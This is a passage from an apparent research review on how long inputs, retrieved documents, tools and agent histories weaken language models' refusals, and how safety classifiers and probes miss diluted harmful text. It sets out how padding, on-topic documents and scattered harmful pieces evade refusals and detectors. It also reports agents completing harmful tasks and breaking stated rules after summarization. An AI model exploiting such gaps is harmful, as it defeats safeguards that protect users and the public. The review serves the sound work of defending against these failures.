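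One likely reason is that the studies exclude different documents. An and colleagues separated safe paragraphs from unsafe ones, while RAG-Safety-Bench separated articles that answer the question from those that don't. An ordinary encyclopedia paragraph may count as safe and still contain the answer. Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39% of the web pages that directly answered a harmful request. If some of An and colleagues' safe paragraphs contained answers, their result combines documents that answer the question with documents that don't, which RAG-Safety-Bench keeps separate.

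The accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this could matter. The model gave the harmful information 41.3% of the time when the article contained it and 4.3% of the time when the articles were only on-topic. If 26% of the document sets contained the answer, the combined rate would be

0.26 × 41.3% + 0.74 × 4.3% = 14%

This is 7.6 points above the model's 6.4% without documents, which equals the rise An and colleagues found with safe paragraphs. The calculation combines accuracy results with safety results and uses two different Llama versions, so it shows only that the two results can be compatible. Checking An and colleagues' safe paragraphs for answers would test the explanation directly.

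Differences between models are also part of the explanation. The web-page study supports this, because it shares three models with RAG-Safety-Bench. The table shows average harm on the five-point scale when the model fetched a page that opposed the request.

| Model | No page | Opposing page | Unsafe rate with on-topic articles in RAG-Safety-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | Above the rate without documents |
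| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | About the same or lower |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | About the same or lower |

In both studies, on-topic text that didn't contain the answer clearly affected Qwen but had little or no effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma. The small increase for Llama could be due to chance. Because the studies used different questions, documents and scoring, their agreement is good evidence that the effect depends on the model. Qwen's result in RAG-Safety-Bench is therefore unlikely to be specific to that benchmark.

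The kinds of request also differ. RAG-Safety-Bench uses questions about facts found in particular articles and leaves out requests to write harmful content. A model that doesn't already know such a fact needs a document that contains it. HarmBench, which Nawal and colleagues used, also includes writing tasks, such as composing a threat. These require no special information, so a page that only mentions the topic could be enough to elicit a harmful response.

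The instructions may explain why random articles lowered harm so much in RAG-Safety-Bench. The models were told to use their own knowledge when they had no documents, and to use only the documents when they had them, so the two conditions differ in instruction as well as text. With random articles, Gemma's accurate harmful answers fell from about 89 to 7, as one would expect if the model followed the instruction and stopped using what it knew. Nawal and colleagues asked for a response based on the page but did not forbid other knowledge, and unrelated pages left average harm almost unchanged. Testing random articles with both instructions would show how much of the improvement comes from the wording.

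None of these results shows what happens in very long inputs. Five paragraphs come to a few pages at most. The articles in RAG-Safety-Bench are longer, but each is capped at 12,000 characters, so three come to at most about 9,000 tokens, or 7% of a 128,000-token context window. The conditions also differ in length. In the one example published in full, the article with the answer has about 9,200 characters, while the on-topic articles total 33,900 and the random ones 8,300. The shorter input with the answer did more harm overall than the longer on-topic one, so length can't explain that difference. But because the random articles are short, they are weak evidence for Indira Saravanan and Fraser's conclusion that long context alone doesn't make models unsafe.

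Larger commercial models generally changed less. When models fetched pages that opposed the request, average harm rose by 0.07 points for o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages exclude requests about copyrighted text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. This benchmark therefore has no commercial-model results for documents that contain the harmful answer, which had the largest effect in their study.

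## Agents with long working contexts

A basic RAG system fetches documents once and then answers. An agent repeatedly chooses a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the program that runs the agent sends it the whole history each time. A harmful task from the start of a session can end up surrounded by a lot of text, even though nobody added filler.

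### How the input fills up

An agent's input is longer than a chatbot's even before the agent takes its first step. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists three additions: a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and a specification of each tool.

Every step adds the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output to the context. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) notes that the history grows with the number of steps times the average output length, so 50 steps that each return 1,000 tokens add 50,000 tokens. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes sessions of hundreds of steps. By the time a robot arm nears an obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens have been added since the instruction to avoid it.

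### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues took their 44 agent tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers categories such as fraud and disinformation. The main tests used the easiest of each task's four versions, which names the first tool to call and spells out the steps, so that poor planning would not limit the results. A rubric scores how much of the task the agent completes, separately from whether it refuses.

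The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference text on the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. It came before the task, like a history of earlier work, or after it, like material that a user adds later. The table shows the results as more random tokens were added after the task.

| Model | Longest padding in main tests | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---:|---|---|
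| GPT-4.1-nano | 200,000 | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | About 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 150,000 | Stayed very high | Stable to 10,000, not tested further |

The paper gives conflicting refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens. The abstract puts the rate at about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the original 80%. Either fall is too large to be chance, since with 44 tasks a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

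### Why fewer refusals did not mean more harm

Grok 4 Fast's falling refusal rate is less alarming than it looks, because at 200,000 tokens its harm score (the rubric's score on harmful tasks) had also dropped sharply, and the model couldn't complete the harmless tasks either.

Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to fall at 5,000 tokens, and its ability collapsed after 50,000. The range between those two lengths is more informative, and the model's harm score there stayed close to its score without padding.

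Of the four models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a harm score that rose. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks, while its ability on harmless tasks held up fairly well. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the drop in refusals caused the rise in its harm score. Near the model's maximum input length, refusals jumped and the harm score returned to about its starting level.

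For GPT-4.1-nano, the harm score fell to about a third of its original value, while the score on harmless tasks fell to half. If confusion alone had caused the extra refusals, both scores should have fallen by about the same factor. Multiplying the factor for lost ability (40 / 80) by the factor for increased refusals (60 / 95) gives 0.32, close to the measured third. Some of the extra refusals were therefore probably specific to harmful tasks, although the figures are too rounded to be sure.

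GPT-4.1-nano's harm score also varied with the kind of padding. It was highest with fiction, followed by reference text, random tokens and other tasks. On-topic text therefore did not make this agent more harmful than unrelated prose did, unlike in LongSafety and the haystack study. Hadeliya and colleagues chose reference text on broad categories such as disinformation to avoid giving hints about the task. The low score with other tasks is also hard to interpret, because some of those tasks were harmful and could have triggered refusals themselves.

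GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task. In the browser-agent test, by contrast, a harmful goal did more damage when it came at the start of the input. When up to 200,000 tokens separated the task from the reply, the loss of ability probably outweighed any weakening of refusals. Real agent histories also contain code and tool output, which these tests did not include.

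### Refusals that come after the agent has acted

An agent can carry out part of a harmful task before it refuses, whereas a chatbot that refuses has usually done nothing harmful. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal "delayed" if the agent makes at least one tool call before refusing. For example, an agent might run a harmful search and then decline to post the result on social media. Delayed and immediate refusals count equally toward the refusal rate, but under AgentHarm's rubric an agent can receive partial credit for the steps it completed.

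Only a small share of refusals were delayed until after the agent had started the task, but that share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok 4 Fast. This does not necessarily mean that Grok 4 Fast made more delayed refusals, because it also refused less often overall as inputs grew. For example, if immediate refusals fell from 34 to 14 and delayed ones stayed at two, the delayed share would rise from 6% to 13%.

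The delayed refusal is hard to justify here, because the detailed instructions gave the agent the whole plan before its first step. In ordinary use, refusing late can be the right response, since the harm may only become apparent in a page the agent fetches.

Acting first may also make a later refusal less likely. Nawal and colleagues found that average harm across eight open models was 2.66 on the five-point scale when agents fetched a web page in response to a harmful request, and 2.44 when they had fetched the same page in an earlier, harmless turn. Adding an unrelated harmless turn before the combined request produced only about 35% of this reduction, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain it. Putting one or two more exchanges between the fetch and the request changed little, which is also evidence against distance as the cause.

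Nawal and colleagues use the term "commitment bias" for a model's being less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has fetched a page for it. Five of six commercial models showed a difference in the same direction, from 0.04 to 0.31 points, but DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when it had fetched the page earlier.

### Agents that search

Yu and colleagues compared five models with and without search tools. The table shows refusal rates on one of their two sets of harmful requests. The last column is for versions of the open models that other developers had altered to remove refusals.

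| Model | No search | Wikipedia search | Web search | No search, altered to remove refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | — |

Search lowered refusals in every model. Yu and colleagues also conclude that search can bring refusals down to the level of the altered models, but the altered Llama and Gemma still refused at least three quarters of these requests. The alteration did work on Qwen, and the original Qwen with search refused far more often than the altered version without search.

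The retrieved text itself appears to account for little of the safety loss, since retrieving more than one document added little to that loss. Better search made no clear difference to safety either. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B, an improved agent was often slightly safer than the original, though its rate of finding the right documents on a separate fact-checking test had risen from 16.8% to 49.7%.

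This shows that the amount and accuracy of retrieved text mattered little. Its content may still matter, because the agents searched for material related to the request, so topic didn't vary independently. When Nawal and colleagues varied the topic, off-topic pages left average harm almost unchanged, even though the agent still made a tool call. The first relevant document may cause most of the harm, with later ones adding little.

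Training a search agent to answer questions better can also make it less safe. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Harmful answers were more common when the agent chose to search, although a model already inclined to comply is also more likely to search. Training that also rewarded safety cut harmful answers by more than 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model, with similar accuracy on ordinary questions.

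### Tools can weaken refusals without a long history

An agent may refuse less often before it has fetched anything. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models AgentHarm requests in several settings. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models, with a range in the third column because the researchers used two versions of that setting.

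| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools listed, instruction to reply in text | Tools listed, instruction to act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5–55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0–81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6–88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0–87.1% | 78.0% |

Agent-style instructions alone had little effect, but listing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models. The scoring method also changed at that step, from a judge model that read the reply to a check for harmful tool calls, so the direction of the effect on refusals is more certain than its size.

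A list of tools also makes the input longer, so Pan and colleagues controlled for length by padding a chatbot's input with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the agent's. They measured how well an internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.927 for the ordinary chatbot, 0.916 for the padded chatbot and 0.740 for the agent. The model refused 58% of these harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

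The format of the specifications mattered more than their content. Rewriting them as plain text raised the score to 0.885, while keeping the code-like format but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones raised it only to 0.776. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate the format with taking action. Adding tools to a chatbot therefore changes more than the length of its input, so comparing an agent with a chatbot can't isolate the effect of length.

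Newer models also refuse less often with tools, though the change is usually smaller. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with images. All 11 refused fewer requests with tools such as image zoom and text recognition. The share they failed to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

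Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew. Takehi and colleagues take this as evidence that tool outputs dilute the original request, but the model decides how many calls to make and has little reason to make another if it is about to refuse. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer was a more direct test, and it reduced failures by 7.6% on average. When a fake zoom tool returned the original image unchanged, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool, so new information from the tool was not the main cause.

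### Late in a long session

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a successful interaction makes an agent more trusting. A simulated customer completed an unrelated harmless task with a shop's assistant before pressing it to break company policy. The earlier task raised the failure rate by 17% on average across six models, but it also made the conversation longer, which could explain some of the increase. The failure rate includes cases where the agent resisted the forbidden request but then failed to complete a permitted alternative.

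*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in sessions averaging 14.7 turns and found that some unsafe actions came only after several safe steps. The rate of unsafe completions was 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral also refused permitted tasks more often (33% against 7%), so a general willingness to act doesn't explain its failures. In many of these sessions, a simulated user adapted its requests to the agent's replies, so late failures may result from that pressure rather than from session length.

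Agents can also lose track of their rules in long sessions, because the program often replaces older parts of the history with a summary, which can leave the rules out. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on requests that went against a rule stated earlier in the session. No model broke a rule with the full history in view, but after summarization the models broke one in 30% of cases. In a check on five of the models, which also included deliberate attempts to corrupt the summary, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

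Refusals learned in training held up much better. Summarization raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Agents continued to protect a customer's social security number even when the summary left out the rule. Most harmful requests in the other studies violate general safety norms, so losing a written rule should weaken refusals less in those cases.

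*The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the same explanation. Five models never crossed a stated limit when given the full history or a summary that kept the limit, but they crossed it in 87% of cases when the summary omitted it. Chen also found no violations by GLM-5.1 in an unsummarized history of 5,900 tokens, but that history is too short to rule out an effect of length in sessions that fill a modern context window.

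A model can stop following a rule that is still in its input. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), three models increasingly broke prohibitions as harmless material accumulated, but kept following instructions to do something. Gemma 4 31B never broke the prohibition in the main comparison, which was a ban on bullet points. A model has far less reason to obey such a ban than to maintain a refusal it learned in safety training.

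## Detecting harmful text inside long inputs

Many companies back up the answering model's own refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or responses safe or unsafe, and block what it flags. A classifier that catches a harmful request inside a long document can stop it even if the document has made the answering model less likely to refuse. But developers train and test most classifiers on short texts, and long inputs make classifiers less reliable too.

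### One unsafe passage in up to 32,000 words

The broadest test is *LongGuard*, published in August 2026. The researchers took labeled passages from 17 public safety benchmarks and surrounded each one with harmless Wikipedia text, making inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. They first discarded any Wikipedia text that a group of classifiers had flagged. In 12,800 of the 30,400 inputs, the labeled passage is safe, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything.

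Researchers tested 13 classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 configurations. Unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a classifier flags, fell in all 15.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words | Safe recall, 250 → 32,000 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% → 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 67% → 78% |
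| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% | 85% → 95% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64% | 17% | 25% | 92% → 85% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 56% | 9% | 7% | 93% → 99% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 84% → 57% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 96% → 100% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 87% → 88% |

*LongGuard* describes the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every classifier. NemotronGuardV2 rose from 17% at 4,000 words to 25% at 32,000, too large a rise to be chance with 2,200 unsafe inputs at each length. NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 also rose slightly between 16,000 and 32,000 words.

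Safe recall barely changed on average, but the changes in individual configurations ranged from −32 to +17 points. (The text reports an average fall of 1.3 points, but the published table gives a rise of 1.3.) Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 configurations because the classifier drifted toward labeling everything safe. ShieldGemma labeled every input safe from 16,000 words on, so it had perfect safe recall but detected no harmful text.

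Two of the classifiers with falling safe recall often failed to give a readable verdict. At 32,000 words, this happened with 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's. The scoring counts an unreadable verdict as a miss on unsafe text and a false alarm on safe text. A company that blocked every input without a readable verdict would catch more unsafe inputs than the table shows, with no more false alarms than the scoring already counts.

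Recall also declines with filler other than Wikipedia text. Six of the classifiers lost an average of 41 points of unsafe recall with chat conversations as filler, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Dilution and length

Most of this decline seems to come from dilution, the unsafe passage's shrinking share of the input. Recall fell by 51 points when the filler was harmless text, but by only 18 when it was copies of the passage. This comparison doesn't separate dilution from length exactly, because hundreds of copies give the classifier hundreds of chances to notice the passage, which could hide some of the damage from length. Still, most of these classifiers can recognize unsafe text in a very long input if there is enough of it. On average, they flagged 68% of the 32,000-word inputs that consisted only of copies.

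A detector can also fail on long inputs without much dilution. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests a detector that has no training stage of its own. The detector compares a language model's internal state at the end of an input with stored states from 50 safe and 50 unsafe short examples. It scored a random unsafe input higher than a random safe one 74% of the time for inputs of up to 256 tokens, but only 55% of the time for inputs over 1,000 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

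The harm ran throughout these long prompts, and a separate detector worked about equally well on the first, middle and last 256 tokens, so dilution is unlikely to be the main cause. Internal states shift as inputs get longer, and the long inputs no longer resembled the stored short examples. Storing longer examples raised the score from 0.55 to 0.72, and reading the internal state every 256 tokens instead of only at the end raised it to 0.83. The test covered two small models and inputs of up to 6,500 tokens.

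*LongGuard* also found that position and topic affected recall. For user prompts of 16,000 words, recall was 31 points higher when the unsafe passage was at either end than when it was further inside. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage raised recall by 2 to 4 points over random filler. The researchers suggest that on-topic filler keeps the classifier sensitive to the risky subject, but they didn't test this. But in several answering models, on-topic text weakened refusals more than unrelated text did.

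### From attention to the verdict

To see how dilution changes a verdict, the researchers looked inside six of the classifiers. Each one reaches its verdict at a particular token, after it has processed the whole input. They measured how much attention the model gives the unsafe passage at that token and then calculated

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

A positive margin means that the classifier flags the input.

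As harmless text drew attention away from the passage, the average margin shrank in all six classifiers and recall dropped. When copies of the passage replaced the harmless text, attention didn't fall and the margins showed no consistent decline. Across the six classifiers and eight lengths, the correlation between attention and margin was 0.65 after controlling for length, and the correlation between margin and recall was 0.83. These correlations are based on 48 data points from only six models, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments that changed what a classifier could attend to.

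In the first of these, the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the classifier's own instructions. At lengths of 8,000 words and more, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, the classifiers flagged 24% of inputs. So shortening the text isn't enough, and the unsafe passage has to be visible. The 24% also suggests that some of the 47.8% came from false alarms on the filler rather than from detecting the passage, although hiding most of an input may itself make a classifier behave oddly.

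The second experiment changed how strongly the classifiers attended to the passage. A language model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and the 5% of heads that attended most to the unsafe passage accounted for 28 to 52% of all attention to it. Strengthening selected heads produced the 6.4-point gain in recall mentioned earlier, while strengthening the same number of randomly chosen heads changed recall by at most 0.3 points. The 6.4-point gain is still small compared with the 22 points gained by hiding the filler.

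### Chunked detection and attention sharpening

The simplest remedy for dilution is to split the input into chunks, classify each one separately and flag the whole input if any chunk is unsafe. A harmful 100-word passage then makes up about 20% of a 512-word chunk, however long the document is. This is already common practice. For example, Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the parts in parallel when using *Prompt Guard*, its small classifier with a 512-token window.

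*LongGuard* tests splitting the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words. It also tests attention sharpening, which leaves the input whole and divides the attention scores in selected heads by a number τ below 1 before the model turns them into weights. This raises the ratio between any two weights to the power 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, a token with three times the weight of another ends up with nine times the weight. The method uses heads that already give more weight to unsafe passages, so sharpening increases that weight without anyone having to know where the passages are.

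The researchers chose the settings for both remedies based on input length and whether the text was a prompt or a response. They ran the unmodified classifier first and applied the remedy only if that classifier flagged nothing. The table shows averages for six classifiers. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe.

| Measure | Unmodified | Chunked | Sharpened |
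|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 on *LongGuard*'s own inputs | 65% | 82% | 76% |
| False alarms on the safe ones among them | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Recall on many-shot jailbreaks | 74% | 100% | 80% |
| Recall on inputs from the haystack attack | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Tokens processed for 32,000 words, relative to one pass | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The haystack row is relevant to the attack in which Shah and colleagues surrounded a harmful request with on-topic text. The unmodified classifiers missed about a third of the inputs in this row on average, but their recall ranged from 35% for NemotronGuardV2 to 93% for the strict version of Qwen3Guard. The choice of classifier affected recall more than either remedy did.

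Some averages also depend heavily on a single model. Without chunking, YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 11% of the many-shot jailbreaks because it gave no readable verdict on 88% of them. Chunking raised the share it flagged to 100%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain in that row. PolyGuard, which was already robust, gained nothing overall from chunking.

Chunking takes more compute because the classifier reads the text a second time and each chunk needs its own copy of the instructions. But it works with any classifier, while sharpening requires access to the model's internals.

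### How false alarms add up

Every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and its errors on different chunks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in N chunks is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A 32,000-word document splits into 63 chunks of 512 words. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless document is 1 − 0.99⁶³, or about 47%. To keep that chance at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 6,300.

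The measured false alarm rates rose much more slowly than this formula predicts from the classifiers' error on short inputs. With 512-word chunks, the six classifiers flagged 14% of safe inputs that fit in one chunk, 22% of those with eight chunks and 35% of those with 64. If each chunk had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, a safe input with 64 chunks would almost certainly have been flagged.

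The difference arises because the chunks aren't equally difficult. Each safe input contains one passage from a safety benchmark, often chosen to sound risky, and the rest is Wikipedia text that other classifiers had already passed. Suppose the difficult passage still causes a false alarm 14.2% of the time and each of the other 63 chunks does so with probability q. Then

0.858 × (1 − q)⁶³ = 0.651

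which gives q of about 0.4%. Ordinary documents haven't gone through such a filter, so q could be higher in practice. Smaller chunks made things worse: 64-word chunks turned the longest inputs into 512 pieces, and the false-alarm rate reached 75%.

F1 understates this problem because 58% of the benchmark's inputs are unsafe. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs were unsafe, chunked detection at the average rates above would catch about 84 of them but also flag roughly 2,900 safe inputs, so only one flag in 36 would be correct. Everyday documents are less likely to look risky than the benchmark's safe passages, so the share of correct flags should be higher in practice. But a company that automatically blocked every flagged document would still turn away many legitimate users.

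*AprielGuard* (2025), a report from the software company ServiceNow, describes a case where false alarms may have added up across chunks. Its researchers ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 in overlapping chunks on records of agents' work, which were up to 32,000 tokens long. The classifier flagged 71% of the harmless records, compared with 17% of harmless inputs in ordinary tests of adversarial prompts. If each chunk had an independent 17% chance of being flagged, seven chunks would be enough to produce the higher figure. But chunking may not be the cause, because a version of IBM's Granite Guardian that read the records whole flagged 90% of the harmless ones, compared with 16% of harmless inputs in the ordinary tests. Agents' records are full of commands and tool calls, which a classifier that hasn't seen such records before could mistake for attacks.

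ServiceNow's classifier, trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, caught 77% of the unsafe records with 2% false alarms. Every other classifier in the comparison either missed more than half of the unsafe records or flagged at least 64% of the safe ones. Training on long texts may explain the better result, but ServiceNow also built the test and included similar agent records in the classifier's training data.

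### Finding the harmful sentences

A moderator often needs to know which sentences in a text are harmful. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general-purpose models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) numbered lists of social media posts and comments and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. Most lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens.

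The models found fewer of the harmful sentences when the lists gained harmless ones and the number of harmful ones stayed the same. This is the same dilution effect, though harmful text made up a much larger share of these lists. The share was 5 to 50% in the tests that fixed it, while the unsafe passage often makes up less than 0.5% of a long *LongGuard* input.

Judging sentences one at a time is the extreme form of chunking, and it can produce many false alarms. Llama 3 caught 98% of toxic comments this way, but it flagged 37% of all comments when only 11% were toxic, which means it flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. At this rate, a page of 20 harmless sentences would almost certainly contain at least one flagged sentence.

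When given a whole list, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the list helps a model estimate how common harmful sentences are without helping it locate them. The surrounding text that lowers recall may therefore also reduce false alarms, a benefit that would be lost if a classifier were given each piece alone.

The models generally found harm most reliably at the beginning of the list and least reliably at the end. In the haystack study, however, models answering a question were more likely to fulfill a harmful request at the start of an input than at the end. If those models detect harm at the start as well as the models searching for it do, their problem is more likely a failure to act on what they detect. But a model told to look for harm may process text differently from one answering a question.

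### Probes trained on short inputs

Running a second language model over every input takes a lot of computation. A probe is a detector that adds very little, because it reads the internal activations the answering model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on requests placed among whole code repositories, in inputs approaching Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

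The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so a large amount of harmless text can mask a short harmful request. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 500-token input the average is +1.2, which the probe flags if the threshold is zero. In a 900,000-token input the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for entirely harmless text.

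| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
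| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Taking the highest score instead of the average removes dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. But a longer text has more tokens that might score high by accident, which is the same trade-off as in chunked detection. One larger probe of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The 10-token window is a compromise, because a single stray token is less likely to trigger it.

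*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a related fix for a detector that averages harm scores over sentences. Giving more weight to high-scoring parts made the detector resistant to added harmless text without causing more false alarms.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The better designs are hard to rank because the published percentages for most detectors are consistent with a test set of only 231 long attacks, where the difference between 3.0% and 0.4% would be six attacks. Kramár and colleagues also found that total error was lowest when a probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain 8%, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

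The window-based probe handled long inputs much better than disguised attacks. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Harm that no single chunk contains

Chunks and windows help when the unsafe text is all in one place. Ronchetti also tried the kNNGuard detector on a different task, checking whether an answer agreed with a retrieved passage. On that task, reading the internal state every 256 tokens lowered the score on long inputs from 0.61 to 0.56. The answer came at the end of the input, so the earlier readings contained no information about it.

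A harmful aim that a reader must infer from scattered pieces poses the same difficulty. In nearly half of the sets of pieces Fu and colleagues created, a checking model found no sign of harm in any single piece. If such pieces fall into different chunks, a chunked classifier has nothing to flag. Sharpening attention keeps the input whole but relies on heads that respond to passages that are unsafe on their own. *LongGuard* doesn't test either method on scattered pieces.

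## Defenses that separate the request from its surroundings

A safety classifier that reads a whole document has to find the harmful part. Other defenses start from the user's request and try to keep the accompanying text from changing how the model responds. Developers can do this when they assemble the input, while the model prepares its answer, before the model reads anything, or in training.

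### Putting the request last

If users upload files and type questions in separate fields, the system can always place the question after the files. This order is a sensible precaution that takes almost no extra work, since harmful requests in tests by Shah and colleagues succeeded less often at the end of a long input than at the start. It's harder to apply when a user pastes a document and a request into one message, because the system must first separate the two. It also doesn't protect against a harmful request inside the document.

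A system can instead leave the request where it is and repeat it just before the reply. Repeating the request modestly reduced failures to refuse in Takehi and colleagues' tests of models that use tools. With a long document, repetition would also make the request harder to overlook, which could raise both the refusal rate and the attack success rate, so a test of this defense has to measure both.

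### Safety prompts

A safety prompt is a safety instruction that the system adds to the user's input. Lu and colleagues tested two existing ones on their LongSafety benchmark. Self-Reminder is a reminder to respond responsibly, and Goal Prioritization is an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The table shows the safety rates.

| Model | Input | No safety prompt | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization |
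|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Instruction alone | 73.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | With document | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Instruction alone | 64.2% | 93.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | With document | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction alone | 76.6% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With document | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction alone | 74.2% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
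| Llama-3.1-8B | With document | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% |

Both prompts made all four models safer, and Goal Prioritization had the larger effect. It cut the short-long gap from 61 points to 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33 points to 3 for GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's remaining gap arises because a case with a document counts as safe only if the responses in both placements are safe. Squaring GPT-4o's 97.9% safety rate on short inputs gives 95.8%, close to the measured 95.2%. The same calculation gives 92.5% for Llama and 87.4% for Qwen, which are 8 and 12 points above their measured rates. A better placement could therefore add at most 4.8 points for GPT-4o with Goal Prioritization.

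Lu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Every LongSafety instruction is meant to carry a risk, so a model that refused everything would get a nearly perfect score. The results therefore don't show whether the prompts helped the models recognize harm or made them refuse more requests of every kind.

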